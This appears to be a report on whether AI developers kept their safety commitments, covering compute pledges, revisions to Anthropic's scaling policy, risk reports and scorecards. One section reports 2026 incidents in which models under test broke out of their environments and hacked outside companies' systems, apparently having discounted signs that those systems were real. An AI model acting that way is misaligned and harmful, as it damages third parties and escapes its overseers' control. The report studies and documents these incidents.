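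Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after Altman's return in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. The other said the shortage had existed from the start.

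According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI disputes that this broke the promise. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding that commitment. The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI dedicated the 20% to solving the control of superintelligent AI, and although it called the new team its main bet, it expected many other teams to contribute. Critics reply that everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, and that the company never corrected them.

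The timing is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 1% to 2% a year for three years, then 14% to 17% in the final year, which ends in July 2027. The pledge was also for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its compute had since grown tenfold, the whole pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

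So it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, though much easier to show that it did not do what people had expected. In the earlier model of trust, a promise binds a firm best when everyone can see whether the firm has kept it. Everyone could have checked this promise only if OpenAI had published how it divided its compute.

### A survey and two bets

*Big Picture AI Safety*, the closest thing here to a survey of opinion from before these disputes, presents interviews with 17 specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, mainly because competition among them could speed up AI development and encourage them to cut corners. Three thought the community was too close to the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher, compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having founders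 who were very worried about climate change.

These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about the companies. No one gave a probability that a particular company would break a particular promise. Someone can also wish a developer didn't exist while thinking it completely honest.

In 2024, the LessWrong writer with the bad impression of OpenAI did give a probability, of around 40%, that in four years he would think safety researchers should clearly have stopped working there completely. The forecast has a date, but it is about his own future opinion, and he will be the judge. When another forum member wanted to bet on a critical comment about OpenAI, he proposed that the two of them and a neutral third person discuss it for half an hour in two years and then vote. Both methods would record whether opinions changed, not necessarily whether OpenAI had done anything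 wrong.

A better question would name an act and a deadline, such as whether OpenAI will publish a safety document within a week of releasing its next model. The Metaculus question about FTX was of this kind. Such questions cover less than people want to know about a company's character, but their answers can be checked against what the company does.

### Would Anthropic stay behind the frontier?

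Many people supported Anthropic because they believed it would study powerful models without racing to build them. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Dario Amodei that the company had a policy of not pushing the frontier of AI capability. The blogger Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the same impression. As he recalled it, Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only "second-best" ones until a competitor had caught up. Samin says that Nishad Singh, the former FTX executive and another early investor, had the same understanding.

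Anthropic's public statements were weaker. In March 2023 it wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It also said it had held back its first chatbot in 2022 and released it once the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed the best models then available. Many later releases also outperformed the best models available when they came out.

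Several Anthropic employees told the LessWrong writer that the supposed policy had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do. Listeners may have inferred a firmer commitment than Amodei intended. He may also have changed his mind without saying so, or chosen words that would reassure people without binding him. The three matching impressions are not independent, since they all rely on how Amodei talked in private.

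Anthropic's behavior fitted the belief for a while, because its first two public chatbots were clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But Anthropic was not yet able to lead, so those releases could not show whether it would hold back once it could. Anthropic did not commit misconduct under the strict definition, because it never made the promise publicly or explicitly. Still, investors and job applicants who relied on the promise were wrong about what the company would do.

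### Eight revisions of a safety policy

Anthropic made explicit public promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy named dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place.

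The changelog in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists eight revisions, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Dropped or loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of model improvements, instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and adapt no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
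| 2.1 | March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | A threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Protection against theft of models by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause; promise to protect future models against theft by states whatever rivals do | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
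| 3.1 | April 2026 | Rewording of the AI research threshold | A statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | | Power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewording of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | Duty to disclose each redaction |

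Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. It said, for instance, that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Its main argument for version 3.0 was that if it stopped to add safeguards and competitors did not, less careful developers would take the lead (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic also thought that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting this could force it to stop.

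Hubinger had called such policies "pauses done right" in October 2023, and told the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* that opposing them for not going far enough was a mistake. His optimism about Anthropic's own promise lasted less than two and a half years. People who had doubted that a safety policy would survive competition were right about its most demanding part, but Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced. In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

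### Is an announced revision a broken promise?

Anthropic describes version 3.0 as an improvement based on more than two years' experience, and writes that it wants to reinforce what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). On this view, a company has not broken its word if it publishes a policy, says that it will update the policy, and then explains the update.

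The earlier policies also contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had always been conditional. They say they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept.

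But they also write that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. A promise to pause is valuable largely because others can rely on it when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, it has committed to little more than giving notice. Eleven more companies had also built on the policy by adopting similar frameworks, which lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on.

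The announcement matters for judging Anthropic's honesty. Version 3.0 is not a breach under this report's definition of misconduct, because Anthropic openly withdrew the promise first. But an employee choosing where to work, or a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary policies, may care more about whether the safeguard will still exist in three years. They could be wrong to rely on Anthropic's long-term plans even if its announcements are honest.

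### Samin's case against Anthropic

In late 2025 Samin published a long argument that Anthropic's leadership was untrustworthy. He accused the company of misleading people about the AI frontier, quietly weakening its safety policy, using secret non-disparagement agreements, lobbying against strong regulation, and setting up a board and trust too weak to restrain it. He urged employees to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave.

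Some of the charges are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The changelog shows what Anthropic removed from its policy, but not that it tried to hide the removals. The charge about the frontier depends on private conversations. Samin suspected, without having seen the relevant agreement, that the trust's directors might be unable to dismiss the chief executive. He also passed on a claim about Anthropic's motives for supporting export rules, but acknowledged that he had been unable to confirm it with several sources.

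The lobbying charge is partly a matter of interpretation. Samin says Anthropic tried to weaken SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and that the interests of Amazon, a major investor, influenced its position. Anthropic did ask for large changes. After legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to the governor in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company seeking a weaker law would write much the same letters whether it disliked regulation or thought the draft was bad.

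One commenter on LessWrong argued that calling a company trustworthy or untrustworthy is a "type error". They said the word is too vague to test because a company consists of executives, staff, directors and investors who influence different decisions. Someone else objected that companies still make decisions as a body, and that people can ask whether a company does what it says.

The person who called it a type error thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own actions when they talked about the frontier, and that many employees took them too literally. But he also thought that pushing the frontier had probably been good, and that leaders had sometimes been right to ignore what safety-minded staff wanted. His main worry was that the leaders were much less afraid than he was of AI systems turning against people and, even if perfectly honest, might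 go ahead on ambiguous evidence.

Some of Samin's questions amount to forecasts. He asked whether Anthropic's leaders would keep their promises if doing so meant falling behind in the race. A few months later they dropped the promise to pause and gave that reason. He also asked whether they would draw attention to promises they dropped. He clearly expected that they would not, but they drew attention to this one.

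Samin also doubted that Anthropic would raise the alarm if AI turned out to be hard to control. The company had written in 2023 that it would, and in July 2025 Amodei said that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that it would be unable to control the technology. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic did not pause its own work, and released a new top model two months later. Samin's distrust led him to one good forecast and at least one poor one, which we could not have learned from the word "untrustworthy" alone.

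### What an evaluator found in Anthropic's risk report

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models as of 15 July, stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a sign of danger if AI is the plausible cause.

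The evaluator METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

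The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure Anthropic had been. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had pointed out a related weakness in May, when its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

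METR also studied the company's progress in October, and most of the staff involved judged that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed.

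Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used the published assessment to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

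The evidence for the sceptics' view is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that developers would change or ignore thresholds when crossing one seemed harmless. Anthropic had reworded this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date its report covered. Under the new wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. But the company openly explained the change and four months later declared the threshold met.

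Another, more concrete failure in the August report was that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic's policy allowed different safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, so the gap did not necessarily break a promise, but few readers of the policy would have expected it.

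Outsiders learned about both problems because Anthropic published risk reports and let METR read a private one. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. A count of known faults would make Anthropic look worse than a developer that examined itself less and published nothing, just as well-run firms can receive more complaints through staff hotlines.

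### Late documents at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Safety documents allow a simpler comparison, because anyone can see when a developer publishes them. In 2023 several large developers, including OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would report on the safety tests of significant new models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its full safety document until about 12 weeks later. It had promised a rating for each category of risk but at first gave only an overall rating.

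Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, but the public could already use the model. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a safety document. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called the launch irresponsible or reckless. They worked for competitors, but anyone could easily check that the document was missing. xAI had already missed its own deadline for a safety framework. At the Seoul summit, it had promised a framework by February 2025. It then published a draft and said it would revise it within three months, but the final version came out in August.

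The community had always had a low opinion of xAI's approach to safety. In July 2023, days after the company's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised its plan to make AI safe by making it curious. He objected to the theory behind the plan and did not predict that xAI would miss deadlines. Someone who predicted missed deadlines from a general distrust of xAI would have been right, but the same method would have failed for Meta.

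Meta had a poor reputation in the community because it published the *weights* of its models, the numbers that anyone can use to run and alter them. Protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office in September 2023 over this practice, which Meta cannot undo once others have copies. Meta still met the Seoul deadline with a framework that ruled out releasing systems above a certain level of risk. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it published. Commercial reasons may explain this caution as well as safety does, but the outcome the protesters feared, that Meta would publish everything, looked less likely than before.

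OpenAI, which had the longest record of safety promises, also had the longest of the three delays. Three delays are too few to rank the developers, and their reputations among safety researchers would have given only a rough idea of who would be late.

### State lawsuits and escapes from test environments

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT despite serious risks to users, Fortune reports. Eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October, according to Tech Policy Press. They accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for young users. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

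The lawsuits hardly count as a predictive success for OpenAI's critics in the AI safety community, who mostly worried about superintelligence and Altman's candor. Leike's 2024 complaint that products had taken priority over safety fits the states' accusations better. But ChatGPT has far more users than most of its competitors, so we would expect more people to come to harm while using it, and more lawsuits, even if OpenAI were no more careless than other developers.

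The 2026 incidents in which models got into real computer systems during tests allow a fairer comparison, because they happened at several developers within a few months. An OpenAI model escaped into Hugging Face's systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models breaking into outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

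Roughly speaking, many in the AI community trusted Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the start of 2026 and distrusted OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Both trusted developers had known incidents, as did OpenAI and Meta, while none of these disclosures concerned xAI. Distrust therefore did no better than chance at picking out the developers with incidents. With only five companies, this result could easily be luck, and xAI may have run fewer tests or disclosed less about them.

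There is also a good reason to expect no difference between these developers. They all train models to complete long computer tasks and test how well the models can hack. Honest people can make mistakes in setting up such a test, so opinions about a chief executive's honesty may do little to predict those mistakes. They could be more useful for predicting how a company responds afterward. In its own published assessment, Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems they entered were real, but it found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Comparing the developers' responses would require knowing when each one discovered its incidents and how much it told the companies whose systems its models had entered.

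## Scorecards of AI developers compared with their reputations

People share most of their opinions of AI developers in conversations and forum posts, which makes those opinions hard to compare. A *commitment scorecard* is more systematic. It publicly rates each company on the evidence that it kept a given list of promises. If the ratings matched insiders' opinions and were based on separate evidence, that would be a good reason to take the insiders more seriously.

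### Eight promises and thirty indicators

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behavior, to guard the models' weights against theft, and to report publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on these promises.

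The promises don't specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 indicators, each scored 1 or 0. A company got the point only if they found enough evidence in what it had published about itself up to 31 December 2024. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. Two people guessing would agree on about half. The whole team then discussed the 117 combinations on which the two had disagreed.

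OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic had 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of them. In their summary, Wang and colleagues give Palantir a zero, although the promise does not fit it. Palantir sells data-analysis software and, as far as they know, does not develop frontier models. Their detailed tables give it full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zeros.

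Anthropic also received points by default, earning all four for labelling AI-generated sound and images because its models produced neither. It scored 20 points on the other 26 indicators, or 77%.

### How a sentence in a document earns a point

One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it had published evidence that it restricts access to the weights themselves. Restrictions on data or code did not count.

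1. OpenAI had described an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. It scored 1.
2. Anthropic's safety policy discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically connect them with the weights. It scored 0.
3. Inflection, a smaller developer, had written that it restricts access to data and code. It scored 0.
4. Google had written that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes. It scored 1, although this statement, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, does not mention weights either.

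None of this shows how many people at these companies could have copied the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would have received different scores even if their controls had been identical. Their positions were reversed on a neighboring indicator, about detecting insider threats. Anthropic's policy mentioned a program for this, while Wang and colleagues found no evidence of one at OpenAI.

OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so one more sentence in Anthropic's policy would have tied the two for first place without changing how Anthropic protected its models.

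A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, since the promises were public and each company controls what it publishes.

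A company could also earn a point while acting against the spirit of the promise. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, its document on handling severe risks, although it broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, a year the evidence covers.

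### Why a distrusted company can come first

In 2024, safety researchers mainly complained about OpenAI's secret exit agreements, Sam Altman's honesty and the computing power that the Superalignment team never received. The 30 indicators barely cover these complaints. The closest one is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, and OpenAI missed that point, but so did 13 other companies. OpenAI also lost no points for publishing GPT-4o's safety document 12 weeks late, because Wang and colleagues assessed its reporting on o1 instead.

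OpenAI's first place is therefore not evidence against its critics, since a company can publish more than its rivals even if its chief executive misleads his board. A company with a bad reputation may even have more reason to publish reassuring documents, just as heavy polluters have good reason to launch the programs that social-responsibility raters reward.

Large developers also have an advantage on this kind of list. The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and they average 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned them two points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. These add 6.7 percentage points to a company's score, about a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect how many people a company can pay to write safety documents.

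### Seven experts and their grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgment. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators. The evidence came from company documents, journalism, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then gave letter grades in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

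The experts could consider companies' conduct, which Wang and colleagues mostly could not. The experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They gave xAI an F for current harms, partly because people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including minors. But the institute says it cannot check most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

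Grades have risen since the first edition in December 2024, though not for every company. In that edition, Anthropic received a C, Meta an F, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+. In July 2026, Anthropic kept its C+, OpenAI fell to a C, Meta rose from a D to a D+, and xAI fell from a D to an F.

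Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average was 2.28, and 2.30 would have been a C+. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its behavior did not. Grades can also depend on the law where a company is based. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Chinese regulations make firms there more accountable on some indicators than their Western competitors.

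### Grading safety frameworks

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only the frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. Its most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

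Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from a framework what the company would do. Many companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing, and several measure risk relative to what competitors do. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. In an earlier rating in 2025, SaferAI scored Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower than it had in its first round in October 2024.

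Other groups track the promises from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish such frameworks by February 2025. The UK government published the official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and later added more signatories. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies received an F. Ten had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the promise.

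Meta was one of the ten. It had published a framework on time, but the framework promises very little. For example, it offers certain protections against theft only as far as they are "commercially practicable".

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses a simpler test, listing which companies have published a policy and which signatories have not. It counted xAI's draft as a published policy, while The Midas Project found that xAI fell short. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with a policy. These include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16 signatories, so the count does not mean that 12 of the 16 kept their promise.

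### Do the rankings agree?

The table sets four ratings beside the rough state of opinion in the AI safety community at the start of 2026.

| Developer | White House promises, end of 2024 | SaferAI, 2025 (earlier rating) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Informal opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Mostly trusted |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) | Mostly distrusted |
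| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C (2.01) | Mostly trusted |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | D | D+ (1.32) | Mostly distrusted |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | D | F (0.65) | Mostly distrusted |

There are six ways to pair a trusted developer with a distrusted one. The trusted developer scored higher in five of the six pairs in the July 2026 index and in four in SaferAI's rating. The White House scores omit xAI, which leaves four pairs, and the trusted developer scored higher in two of them, as would be expected by chance. With so few companies, even five out of six is weak evidence, because a random ranking would do at least as well one time in five.

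Most of the disagreement is over OpenAI, which finished above Google DeepMind in all three kinds of rating. DeepMind also finished just below Meta in SaferAI's. People who trust DeepMind more may know something unpublished about its staff or culture. They may also be crediting it for the character of people they know, which would not help an outsider who needs a written commitment.

Microsoft's scores vary even more by question. It came fourth on the White House promises with 73%, but Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, gave it 0% for sharing information about risks and 1% for planning for dangerous AI. Overall rankings can also obscure results such as xAI's 28% for sharing information on the same scorecard, which was close to OpenAI's 32% and well above DeepMind's 13%.

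### Whether the graders add independent evidence

The scorecards share much of their material. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and it also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. All of these groups read the same company documents, so one misleading statement in a document could raise a company's score on every scorecard. If the errors of three scorecards had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the three would count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent sources under the earlier formula.

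The graders may also share opinions. Several of the institute's experts are well-known members of the AI safety community and have surely heard what their colleagues think of each company. On some indicators, companies score higher for agreeing with views that are common in that community. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, although a company that refuses has not broken a promise.

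The pattern in the table would fit this explanation. The White House scores, which follow fixed rules, agree least with informal opinion, and the index that gives experts the most freedom agrees most. But the experts also had evidence that the rules excluded, such as lawsuits and reports of retaliation. If the community's opinions rest on the same events, the experts' scores would match them even if no expert considered a company's reputation.

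There are signs that the experts responded to evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with varied outside testers. The reviewers also found that Alibaba Cloud's models did better than expected on safety tests. Removing the companies' names from the evidence before grading could reveal more, although experts would recognise many of the documents. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers who publicly criticise a company also grade it more harshly.

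The scorecards are most useful to a sceptical reader when they give a reason for each score, because the reader can examine those reasons in a way that isn't possible with a rumour. Wang and colleagues published their reasons for all 480 decisions, so readers can see that Anthropic lost a point over the wording of a policy.

### Early scores and later lapses

None of these ratings was designed as a forecast. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, and the Future of Life Institute tracks how practices change without testing whether a low grade predicts a later lapse. Comparing a few early scores with later events gives mixed results.

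xAI looks like a success for the graders. The Midas Project found its framework incomplete in February 2025, and xAI then missed its own deadline for finishing it and published Grok 4's safety document about six weeks late. But the first of these lapses mostly continued the one that The Midas Project had already recorded.

Google's point for reporting safety evaluations looks like a failed prediction. Google earned it at the end of 2024, and three months later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document. Meta received the only F in the 2024 index, but it published a framework within two months and later became more careful about releasing its models' weights. The grade may have been mistaken, or it may have helped push Meta to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings.

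Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, even though they were the four highest-graded companies in that month's index. Anthropic had also come first in the 2024 index and in The Midas Project's grades before it dropped its promise in February 2026.

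This does not mean that high scores cause companies to weaken their promises. A company can only weaken a promise it has made, and four of the five lowest-graded companies had no safety framework. A scorecard that rewards written promises therefore gives its highest grades to the companies with the most promises to break. Counting broken promises would penalise those companies, so a fair test would measure the share of its promises that each company kept. It would also separate promises that a company openly withdrew, as Anthropic did, from those it broke while they still applied.

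Five developers are too few to test either a scorecard or a reputation. The 16 companies that signed the White House promises offer a better test, because Wang and colleagues fixed the companies' scores at the end of 2024. Researchers could now check whether each company published safety results by the day it released its next major model.

Even that test could detect only a strong relationship. Suppose eight of the 16 companies were late, and that when each punctual company was paired with each late one, the punctual company had the higher early score in 70% of pairs (an AUC of 70%). A random ranking would do at least as well about one time in ten. The researchers would need several promises per company, or several years of releases, to tell a moderately good scorecard from a useless one.
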